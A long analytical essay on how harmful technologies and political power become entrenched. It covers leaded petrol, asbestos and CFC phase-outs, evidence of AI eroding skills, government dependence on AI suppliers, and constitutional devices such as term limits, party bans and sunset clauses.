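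In January 1926, a panel of six medical experts found "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded petrol. The panel had studied few people over a short period, and it warned that wider use might be more dangerous and that the research must continue. But independent research stalled for about forty years. According to Kovarik, 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

### Industry control of lead research

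The lead companies paid for most of the research that took place. They relied on Robert Kehoe, who was at once a professor at the University of Cincinnati, the director of a laboratory named after GM's head of research, and Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe argued that lead in the body is natural and harmless below a threshold, and that the public's levels were far below it. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). American health authorities now follow up any child whose blood lead level is above 3.5 µg/dL.

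The companies also had help inside a leading journal. Rosner (2026) recounts in *Manipulating Science Manipulating Us* that in the 1920s the *American Journal of Public Health* ran an unsigned editorial endorsing the "complete safety" of leaded petrol for the public. Its author, Emery Hayhurst, was secretly a consultant to the manufacturers. Rosner testifies against companies in lead and asbestos lawsuits, so he is not a neutral historian, but the journal's later editors found in its archive that Hayhurst had sat on the editorial committee.

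Widespread exposure to lead made its harm harder to detect. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, point out that virtually all American children once had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood. Researchers therefore had almost no children with low levels to compare them with, and could not identify the effects of low levels until the phase-out of leaded petrol began.

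The main challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was measuring lead in meteorites to date the Earth and kept finding contamination in his samples. In 1965 he reported that the northern hemisphere's atmosphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, so the levels Kehoe called natural were mostly pollution. Patterson lost research funding, and members of the institute's board who worked in the oil industry pressed his dean to fire him.

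In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests and in class, even without symptoms of poisoning. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating data, which led to an inquiry, and in 1991 a law firm representing Ethyl prompted a second. Both inquiries cleared him. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, which later pooled data from several studies, found no threshold below which lead is harmless.

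### The phase-out of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol began to disappear partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and GM favoured converters as the way to achieve them. GM had introduced leaded petrol, but it had sold its share of Ethyl, the company that supplied the lead additive, in 1962, and it now had a reason to want lead removed from petrol.

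Catalytic converters alone would have left older cars burning leaded petrol for years, so the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also proposed a health rule to reduce the lead in all petrol. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule in their first jobs, recall that a lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid post. The industry warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, and one small, old refinery did, supposedly because of the rule.

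An environmental group sued the EPA for delay, and a court gave the agency 30 days to decide whether to limit lead in gasoline. The EPA issued the rule in December 1973. A three-judge panel struck it down in January 1975, but the full court restored it in March 1976, holding that the EPA could act before anyone had proved actual harm. Needleman's study of children's teeth came out three years later.

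The permitted amount of lead in petrol had fallen to 0.1 grams a gallon by 1986, from an average of 2.2 in the early 1970s, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, report that nearly 80% of American children aged one to five had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood in the late 1970s, and less than 5% did in the early 1990s. Bans on lead in paint and plumbing helped, but the decline closely followed the lead content of petrol.

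Leaded petrol continued to affect the people exposed to it after it was no longer sold. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, and by 5.9 points for those born between 1966 and 1970. The estimates for years before 1976 rely on petrol sales because no national survey had yet tested children's blood. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least half of the world's population in the 1970s and 1980s had blood lead levels that would prompt action today.

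Some poorer countries used leaded petrol for decades longer than richer ones. Indonesia planned to stop using it in 2000, the year Britain banned the fuel. But the Serious Fraud Office's *Two More Guilty in Innospec Conspiracy Trial* (2014) reports that the British manufacturer later called Innospec bribed Indonesian officials to keep buying, which significantly prolonged sales against the government's wishes. Peeples (2014) quotes an internal note that put the company's revenue from Indonesia since the planned exit at $277 million.

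In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. A partnership led by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) then helped governments test people's blood and upgrade refineries. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) records that Algeria became the last country to stop using the fuel, in July 2021. The first federal health rule in the United States had come 48 years after Henderson's warning, and the worldwide phase-out took 96 years.

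### Asbestos and CFCs

In 1898, British factory inspectors described the harm done by asbestos dust. Britain limited dust in some factories from 1931, but did not ban blue and brown asbestos until 1985 or white asbestos until 1999. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and builders and manufacturers had put the mineral into roofs, pipes and brakes, each of which needed its own substitute. Some towns depended on mining it. In 2012, Quebec's government offered a C$58 million loan to reopen a mine in the town of Asbestos. A new government cancelled the loan later that year, and Canada banned asbestos in 2018. Russia and a few other countries still mine it.

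As with lead, companies influenced what doctors read. Rosner reports that in 1977 *The Lancet* published an unsigned commentary that dismissed fears about asbestos in cosmetic talc. The author was a paid consultant to Johnson & Johnson, which sold talc, and the journal retracted the piece in 2026.

Governments abandoned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) much faster. Midgley had also helped develop these chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. With small exceptions, rich countries stopped making CFCs by 1996 and other countries by 2010.

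| | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1922 to 1925 | 1898 | 1974 |
| Major restriction | US health rule, 1973 | British ban on blue and brown asbestos, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Worldwide end | 2021, for road vehicles | Not yet | 2010, with small exceptions |
| Substitutes | Known by 1925 | Different for each use | On sale soon after the treaty |
| Producers' position | Ethyl relied heavily on lead | Mines had nothing else to sell | Large producers could sell the substitutes |

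The availability of substitutes does not fully explain why CFCs were abandoned so quickly. Leaded petrol had substitutes in 1925 and stayed in use for decades, while the main replacements for CFCs were not yet on the market when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its search for replacements in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. The treaty gave it a reason to finish developing them.

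It probably mattered more that DuPont had little to lose. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could expect to profit from their replacements. Universities and public agencies did the decisive ozone research, so no company could control the evidence as Kehoe's sponsors in the lead industry had. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join, and a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries to switch.

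Public monitoring continued after the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. CFCs were still easier to phase out than fossil fuels, because they made up a small part of the economy and most consumers hardly noticed the change.

### Dependence that pays for its own defence

Sometimes dependence on a harmful technology only makes it expensive to abandon. Replacing a city's old lead water pipes is very expensive, for example, but no pipe maker earns anything from keeping them in the ground. In other cases, sales of the technology also provide the money and staff to resist change, as when sales of leaded petrol paid for Kehoe's laboratory and Innospec's bribes.

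Suppose a product does 100 units of harm a year, and abandoning it would have a one-time cost of 300. Over ten years, abandoning it would prevent 1,000 units of harm, for a net benefit of 700, so a well-informed government would do it. But if the sellers spend part of their profits on research and lobbying that convince officials the harm is only 20 units a year, officials will expect to prevent only 200 units of harm at a cost of 300, and they will keep the product.

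A subsidy that cut the cost of switching from 300 to 250 would not change the officials' minds, but an independent study that put the harm at even 40 a year would. Help with switching is therefore the right remedy where the cost is the only obstacle, while independent research matters more where income from the product also influences what officials believe.

Asbestos and leaded petrol were self-entrenching in this sense because their sales helped pay for efforts to make the harm harder to trace to its cause. The effect was not permanent for leaded petrol, because a geochemist, a new agency and a carmaker that had sold its stake were all outside the arrangement. CFC producers lobbied too, but they had less to defend and never controlled the science.

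### Whether AI erodes skills

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. Doctors then used the AI in some examinations but not others, and the study compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*.

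Before doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists*. The result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

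The study was observational and covered about six months, so something other than AI may have changed. For example, doctors may have been busier, since the study counted 1,382 examinations after the AI arrived, 734 of them with its help, compared with 795 before. Detection fell in all four centres but by very different amounts, The Hospitalist reports, and doctors found slightly more cancers afterwards, eight compared with six. Those cancer counts are too small to mean much.

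Experiments on learning support the concern more directly, because researchers assigned access to AI at random. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in an exam where no one could use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI help scored 50% on a test of the material, compared with 67% for those without it.

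The students and programmers failed to gain a skill, while the Polish doctors may have lost one. Either problem could leave an organization without people able to replace the system, but the effects of failing to train newcomers take longer to appear. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* calls the delay "capability masking", because good output hides people's declining ability. It cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI tools are now far better than those in the trial, but users may still misjudge what they have gained or lost.

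Dependence can also be emotional. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. It finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### The US government's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also find it hard to drop an AI company they rely on. Claude, made by Anthropic, was the first leading AI model on the US military's classified networks. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, but he gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military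 used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of the order.

Changing suppliers is difficult partly because of the technical work involved, which Tran describes for cloud services. A country that hosts a model in its own data centres may still depend on foreign chips and software updates.

The episode is evidence that switching suppliers was difficult, but it does not show lock-in on the scale of leaded petrol. Six months is a short time to replace software in a large military, and OpenAI agreed to supply the classified networks on the day of Trump's order. It is also unclear whether the government was trying to correct a harm. People who shared Anthropic's objections could see its refusal as a check on the government, while others saw a private company overruling elected leaders. On either view, dependence on Anthropic gave the company influence over a public decision.

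### The economy's exposure to AI investment

An economy can come to depend on AI spending. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for about 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. He cautioned that other industries would have grown more without the AI boom, partly because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

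The sharp fall in AI-related shares in autumn 2026 showed that an economy can also be exposed to a technology through share prices. For example, if households own $50 trillion of shares and cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar they lose, a 10% fall in share prices reduces spending by $150 billion, or about 0.5% of a $30 trillion economy. A government worried about such losses might hesitate to impose a rule that investors dislike, even if voters want it.

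That pressure is plausible but hard to separate from ordinary lobbying. Dependence on AI also funds some political defence of the industry, as the Leading the Future network's election spending shows. Falling share prices could weaken that defence by leaving less money for politics, or strengthen it by making governments more anxious to protect the industry.

AI also creates dependence through data centres, because money spent on their equipment is hard to recover. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependence among the ways AI could worsen environmental damage. It recommends assessing systemic risks before companies release models or greatly expand their infrastructure. Change is easiest at that point, but Collingridge's argument implies that assessors will also know the least about the technology's effects then.

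### Useful technologies and competing suppliers

Nearly every useful technology creates dependence, and people are usually right to accept it. Hospitals rely on electricity, and few sailors mind that they can no longer navigate by the stars. Dependence on AI may be just as acceptable in colonoscopy, where the British COLO-DETECT trial found that AI increased the number of adenomas detected (The Hospitalist, 2025). If the tool is better and always available, it may do patients little harm if doctors lose the skill of finding adenomas unaided.

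Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* reports that doctors in Poland found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations when using AI, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. This weakens the case for depending on the tool, though different patients might explain the gap. The stronger reason for concern is that doctors who can no longer find growths unaided may not realize when the software begins to miss them, whereas everyone in a hospital notices a power cut.

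Competition makes it easier to leave a particular company, as the Defense Department found when it turned to OpenAI, but does less to reduce dependence on the technology itself. Ethyl and DuPont both sold lead additives and went to court to keep them in petrol. Changing AI suppliers does not restore the skills a hospital's doctors have lost, and rival models may make similar mistakes.

Preserving an alternative to a technology takes deliberate effort. Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand, and hospitals could have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI. If AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors find adenomas from 25% to 30%, doing one examination in ten without it would mean missing adenomas in about one more patient in every 200. Hospitals would have to decide whether preserving the skill justifies missing those adenomas, and whether to tell the patients.

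## Legal and constitutional protections against entrenchment

People who write constitutions try to preserve a country's ability to change its government and laws by preventing whoever is in power from changing certain rules. But the devices that protect good rules also make bad ones hard to remove.

Under Fidesz, Hungary's constitution required a two-thirds majority for laws in about 35 areas, including family policy and taxation (Gizińska, 2026, *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*). Such a requirement can protect courts and elections from a government with a narrow majority, but Fidesz also used it to protect its own policies. Tisza could change them only because it won its own two-thirds majority in 2026. With nine fewer seats, it would still have had a large majority but would have needed votes from Fidesz or the radical right.

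Hungary's constitutional amendment of July 2026 narrowed the two-thirds requirement in areas such as tax, public finances and farmland sales. This will benefit any later government, including one led by Fidesz. The change suggests a reasonable principle that constitutions should entrench only the rules that keep correction possible, such as those protecting regular elections and independent courts, and leave policy to ordinary majorities. People will still disagree about which rules qualify, and someone has to enforce them.

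### Militant democracy

Militant democracy means legal powers that let a democracy restrict parties or people who aim to abolish it. Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had emigrated to the United States, argued for it in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937). He thought fascism was mainly a technique for taking power, and that its leaders exploited freedoms they intended to end. He surveyed the measures that European democracies had adopted against fascism, such as bans on party militias and political uniforms, and argued that democracies could temporarily restrict rights to save them.

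West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. Only the federal government or one of the two legislative chambers can request a ban on a national party, and six of the eight judges must agree. These requirements make it harder for a government to ban its rivals. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956, but has banned none since.

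The government applied to ban the far-right NPD on January 30, 2001, but the case ended in scandal, according to Das Parlament. The intelligence services had informants in the party's leadership, so it was unclear how much of the evidence came from people working for the state, and the case collapsed in 2003. In a second case, the court ruled in 2017 that the NPD was hostile to the constitution but too weak to achieve its aims. The party had become politically insignificant by then, so a ban would have been disproportionate, according to the lawyers' association RAV (2026).

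A party can be too small to ban at first and may have millions of voters by the time it is dangerous. Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 20.8% of the vote in the 2025 federal election. *Parteiverbotsverfahren gegen die AfD?* (Hanschmann and Lemken, 2025) argues that a case against such an established party would be completely different from earlier ban cases and would intensify the dilemmas of banning any party.

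Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the AfD as "confirmed right-wing extremist" in May 2025. In February 2026, a court in Cologne ordered the agency to stop using the label until judges decide whether it is lawful, as Shelton and Hallam (2026) report in *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD*. The court found that the classification was not sufficiently proven at that stage, according to the Senat von Berlin, Berlin's state government.

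Supporters of a ban on the AfD are still pressing for one. Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026) reports that experts who analysed the party's programmes, parliamentary motions and officials' statements rated a ban application's chances as good. In August, at least 1,051 jurists called for immediate proceedings, according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) reports that defence minister Boris Pistorius and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, also want the court to examine the party but do not expect it to ban the whole party. The law allows the court to ban part of a party instead.

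In a May 2026 poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47% of respondents opposed a ban on the AfD and 38% favoured one. According to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), the debate has intensified because the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund could become premier of Saxony-Anhalt. Schwarzwälder Bote's *„Sie werden es probieren* (2026) reports that the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, expects an application for a ban in 2027.

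The main objection to party bans is that they take a choice away from voters, which itself weakens a country's ability to correct its mistakes. In August 2024 Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved Move Forward, which had won the most seats in the previous election, because it had campaigned to reform the law against insulting the monarchy. Bans may also fail to remove a movement. Turkey's Constitutional Court banned the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998 and its successor in 2001, and Erdoğan and other former members then founded the AKP. Working democracies have banned too few parties for anyone to measure how often bans prevent a breakdown.

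### Term limits

A term limit removes a president without requiring anyone to prove bad intentions. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's final permitted term was due to end after 2000. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of that term tried to stay in office; outside the strongest democracies, about half did. About two thirds of all attempts succeeded, so the limit failed in roughly two cases in nine.

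None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Forty of the 60 attempts relied mainly on amending it, and 60% of those succeeded. Five presidents introduced a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, which worked every time. Asking judges to reinterpret the term limit worked in five of six cases. Installing a loyal successor failed in four of six cases, although it worked for Vladimir Putin, who kept control while Dmitry Medvedev was president.

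In the cases Versteeg and colleagues studied, courts were a weak defence against presidents trying to stay beyond their term limits. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only one that stopped an attempt, while courts helped in about 30% of the successful ones. Most failed attempts met widespread popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters set fire to the parliament building. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that building broad resistance movements may be more effective than relying on judges. But presidents who are already weak may attract more protest, so the comparison doesn't show how much the protests achieved by themselves.

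A term limit that lets presidents run again later may work better than a permanent ban. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to leave if they can return. Their absence also gives other politicians time to build support. However, a popular leader may regain the office, perhaps after a compliant successor has held it in the meantime. Hungary's new limit for prime ministers does not allow a later return.

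### Stronger protection for some clauses

A constitution can make most of its clauses easy to amend and a few harder. *Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau, 2018) argues that this lets a country update its constitution while protecting the core of its democracy. Changing the protected clauses might require a larger majority, a referendum, or two votes with an election between them. An intervening election is especially useful against a temporary majority, which may lose power before the change takes effect.

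Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states. The Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under this clause. That could mean the clause deters bad amendments or that nobody has seriously tested it.

The wording of amendment rules matters less than who enforces them. Colombia's constitution had no clear tiers of amendment difficulty, and it gave the Constitutional Court explicit power to review only the procedure for passing amendments. In 2010, the court nonetheless blocked a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third consecutive term, and he accepted the decision. Ecuador's constitution had three clearly defined tiers and required its court to decide which one applied. When President Correa proposed ending term limits, the court let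 him use the easiest procedure, which required no referendum. Dixon and Landau attribute the difference mainly to politics, since Correa had far more control over his country's judges.

Ecuador's court did not stop Congress from removing presidential term limits. When protesters demanded a referendum, Congress delayed the change until after the 2017 election, so President Correa had to leave office. His ally Lenín Moreno won, then broke with him and held a referendum in 2018 that restored the limits. In Paraguay in 2017, senators tried to allow presidential re-election through the ordinary amendment procedure, although the constitution required a constituent assembly for changes to term lengths. The lower house rejected the plan after mass protests and pressure from the Catholic Church and the United States.

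Honduras's constitution banned presidential re-election and prohibited any amendment to that ban. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya sought to replace the constitution, and the army removed him in a coup that his opponents justified partly by citing the ban. Six years later, a Supreme Court friendly to President Juan Orlando Hernández declared the ban inapplicable, which allowed him to win a second term.

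Leaders can also weaken the amendment rule before changing the rules it protects. El Salvador's constitution required one legislature to approve an amendment and the next to ratify it, which put an election in between. In January 2025, lawmakers loyal to President Nayib Bukele completed a change that let a single legislature do both. That July, they abolished presidential term limits in one day. A constitution that relies on a delay therefore needs to protect the delay requirement as well as the rules it covers.

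Replacing the whole constitution avoids most of these obstacles. *Constraining Constitutional Change* (Landau and Dixon, 2015) finds that limits on replacement are possible but work only under demanding political conditions. In the 1990s South Africa's negotiators agreed on 34 principles before electing the assembly that would write the final constitution. The new Constitutional Court sent the assembly's first text back because parts of it broke those principles, and the assembly revised it. The limits worked because both sides had reason to honour the deal, whereas the Venezuelan opposition had almost no seats in Chávez's assembly.

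### Independent courts and appointment bodies

Many countries give a judicial council part of the job of choosing the judges who enforce these rules, so that the government cannot choose them alone. PiS could take over Poland's council because the constitution did not specify who should elect the judges on it. A 2017 law gave parliament that choice and ended the sitting members' terms early. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that one of these members should have been able to challenge the removal in court, but by then the new council had nominated many hundreds of judges.

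Germany responded to such cases in December 2024, before it had one of its own, when its parliament wrote the Constitutional Court's size, its judges' twelve-year terms and the ban on their re-election into the Basic Law. A simple majority can therefore no longer add seats. Parliament left the two-thirds majority for electing judges in ordinary law. Putting it in the Basic Law would have stopped a government from choosing judges alone, but also made it harder to get around a minority that blocks every candidate. In the state of Thuringia, for example, the AfD used its third of the seats to hold up the election of a committee that appoints judges. If one federal chamber is deadlocked over a constitutional judge, the Basic Law now allows for the other chamber to elect the judge.

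Staggered terms slow both the capture of a court and its repair. Suppose a court has fifteen judges who serve twelve years each, and their terms end at evenly spaced intervals. Parliament fills 1.25 seats a year, so a new government needs 6.4 years to appoint a majority of eight. With nine-year terms, which Hungary reintroduced in 2026, it would need 4.8 years. In either case, a government would have to win at least two four-year terms, whether it wanted to capture the court or repair it. Fidesz avoided the wait by adding seats, and Tisza shortened it through a retirement age that removed four judges.

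### Money from the European Union

Outside bodies can enforce limits that domestic courts no longer enforce. The European Union can withhold money from a member state whose legal system does not adequately protect the EU budget, and it also made pandemic recovery funds conditional on reforms. These conditions gave it a practical tool against Hungary and Poland. Its older procedure can suspend a country's votes only if all the other governments agree, and the two countries had promised to protect each other.

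According to Csaky (2026), in *What Orbán's departure means for Hungary and for Europe*, about €17 billion for Hungary, or about 7% of the country's yearly output, was still frozen when Fidesz lost power. Nearly €10 billion came from the recovery fund and was due to expire at the end of August 2026. The other €7 billion fell under the budget rule. Roughly ten of the 27 conditions for the money remained wholly or partly unmet.

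Fidesz made some concessions under the pressure. In 2023 Hungary gave the judges' own council more power over the courts, and that December the European Commission released about €10 billion to Hungary. The release came a day before a summit at which the EU needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine, and critics accused the Commission of trading the money for his cooperation. In April 2026 Csaky thought the European Court of Justice would very likely rule that the release had broken EU law.

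The frozen EU money may have affected voters more than it affected Orbán. Unlocking it was central to Tisza's economic programme, and public services were short of funds. Nobody can say how many votes the freeze changed, since the economy was stagnating for other reasons too. Governments that lose funds can also blame Brussels, and the people who depend on the funded projects suffer most directly.

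The EU courts fined Poland €1 million a day in 2021 over a disciplinary body for judges, and the Commission deducted more than €300 million from Poland's EU funds. The governing PiS party abolished the body in 2022 but replaced it with one that critics considered too similar. After PiS lost power, the Commission gave Poland access to up to €137 billion in February 2024, based on the new government's plans. Presidential vetoes then blocked much of the reform. Csaky cites Poland as a warning against rewarding reform before it produces results.

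Withholding money from a new government has drawbacks, however. Holdovers may block the reforms the EU wants, and voters may blame the government for the missing funds. Deadlines also encourage haste. Hungary's consultation on its July amendment was shorter than the eight days Hungarian law requires for draft laws, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) points out. It is unclear how much the EU deadlines contributed.

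### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause is the opposite of entrenchment because it ends a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. If they disagree, the law lapses instead of staying in force as a permanent law would.

Suppose two chambers and a president must all agree to pass a law, and each independently has a 40% chance of opposing a harmful surveillance power. They would repeal a permanent version only 6% of the time (0.4³), but a temporary version would lapse 78% of the time because all three must support its renewal (1 − 0.6³). Expiry dates also endanger good laws. If each has an 80% chance of supporting an election safeguard, they would repeal a permanent version less than 1% of the time, but a temporary one would lapse 49% of the time.

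Real surveillance powers have lapsed much less often. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then made fourteen permanent. It renewed the other two repeatedly until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House and Senate could not agree. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, dates from 2008. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

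Legislators do not decide independently of one another, contrary to the calculation's assumption. They hear the same warnings from intelligence agencies, and none of them wants to be blamed if an attack happens after a power lapses. Agencies also come to depend on a power while it lasts because they build their work around it.

Renewal can still give Congress a chance to correct a law. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of the two temporary PATRIOT Act provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Because the provision was due to expire in June 2015, Congress had to vote on it, and it ended the bulk collection when it renewed the provision. In 2024 a proposal to require warrants for searching Americans' messages under Section 702 failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212. Sunset clauses seem to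 produce amendments more often than they end powers, and they work best when someone has exposed a problem before the vote.

A sunset clause is much weaker if the person who holds the power can renew it. American national emergencies expire after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

Few AI laws have a true expiry date. Utah's 2024 law on AI disclosure would have ended in May 2025, but legislators extended it to 2027. France allowed police to test software that looks for suspicious events in camera footage at the 2024 Olympics and other large gatherings. The trial was due to end in March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it. The government then put another extension in its bill for the 2030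 Winter Games.

Review clauses are more common than expiry dates, but they leave a law in force if nobody acts on the review. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate it every four years. The Act also lets the Commission update some of its details for five years, and this power renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. California's SB 53 requires yearly advice on whether its definitions need updating. Expiry dates would be more useful on laws that restrict correction, such as a federal ban on state AI laws, because states would regain their powers even if Congress did nothing.

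### Who enforces the limits

The people who enforce a constitution must also be made to obey it, so its survival cannot depend on them alone. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) argues that limits on rulers last only when rulers have an interest in respecting them, which they do if enough citizens will resist a breach together. Such resistance is hard to organize because a ruler can harm one group while rewarding another.

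In an example with invented numbers, a ruler can try to rob one of two equal groups each year, chosen at random. The victims lose 3 unless both groups resist, which stops the robbery but loses each group 1. If the ruler tries to rob group A, group B should help A resist, because otherwise the two groups will stop defending each other and B will lose an average of 1.5 a year. Now suppose the ruler gives B a share worth 2 whenever A is robbed. If B helps A, it loses 1 by resisting and gives up the share of 2, for a total of 3. The share also reduces B's expected loss from future robberies to 0.5 a year, so B should help only if it expects the arrangement to last more than six years.

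Like officials facing a coup, a group that wants to resist a constitutional breach needs to know that others see it too. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, which reviews this research, therefore lists publicly clear limits as one condition for a self-enforcing constitution. Term limits meet this condition unusually well because anyone can count a leader's terms. That may help explain why most of the failed attempts to evade them were amendments, which everyone could see. Reinterpretation by a court gives opponents a less obvious breach to organize against.

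Turkey's 2010 package of constitutional amendments combined popular reforms with changes to the courts. Somer and McCoy call such packages a favourite tool for eroding democracy. A rule limiting each amendment to a single subject, which Florida applies to amendments proposed by citizens, would have forced separate votes on the popular reforms and the court changes.

Clear limits do little good if one side has too much to lose by obeying them. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery, which repeatedly threatened it. Rules that restrain majorities can help by making defeat less dangerous. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, examine the common charge that such rules are undemocratic. In Chile, guaranteed seats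 for unelected senators helped reassure the army and its supporters when civilians took over in 1990. But the seats also let the old regime's allies block reforms for years, and Chile abolished them only in 2005.

Self-enforcement is evidently difficult. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) puts the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years. If these constitutions failed at a constant rate, about 11% would survive fifty years.

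### Which routes stay open

The protections differ in who must act when a government breaks the rules, and therefore in how easily that government can disable them.

| Protection | Who must act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Party ban | Government or parliament, then a court | Comes too late, or removes a legitimate rival |
| Term limit | Courts or protesters | New constitution or friendly judges |
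| Protected clauses | Usually a constitutional court | Court looks away, or leaders change the amendment rule |
| Judicial council | Its independent members | Government changes who elects them |
| EU conditions | European Commission and other governments | Political deals, or payment before results |
| Sunset clause | Nobody, since the power ends by default | Routine renewal |

Party bans, term limits and protected clauses may all depend on the same constitutional court. If each had an independent 20% chance of failing, all three would fail together less than 1% of the time. But if they all depend on one court that has a 20% chance of being captured, the chance that they fail together is at least 20%, and adding another clause for that court to enforce hardly reduces it.

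Conditions on EU funding are arguably the most independent route to reversing entrenchment, because Hungary's government could not appoint the people who decided whether to pay. The conditions could penalize Fidesz but not remove it from power, which still required an election. Sunset clauses take effect without anyone enforcing them, but they offer little protection once a leader controls the legislature that votes on renewal. Popular resistance can continue after a court is captured, as it did in Ecuador, but it requires a breach that people can recognize and enough freedom to organize.

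Countries outside the EU have fewer external bodies to turn to, but even a modest one can matter. Of the presidents in Versteeg and colleagues' data who tried to escape a term limit by having a court reinterpret it, only one failed, and that was because a regional court became involved.

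## Whether the normal-technology view of AI answers the entrenchment objection

Courts, elections and regulators are also what Narayanan and Kapoor rely on when they propose that societies handle most AI harms by adapting and recovering. The objection to their view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Resilience requires working institutions.
2. AI can weaken those institutions.
3. The weakening can outrun repair.
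4. Resilience therefore cannot be the main defence against harms of this kind.

The entrenchment objection's premises don't establish its conclusion. Someone could agree that AI can disable the institutions needed to reverse its harms, think this very unlikely, and still rely on resilience. Even if resilience is a weak defence, it may be the best one available, so critics have to show that some alternative would do better.

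### Resilience needs working institutions

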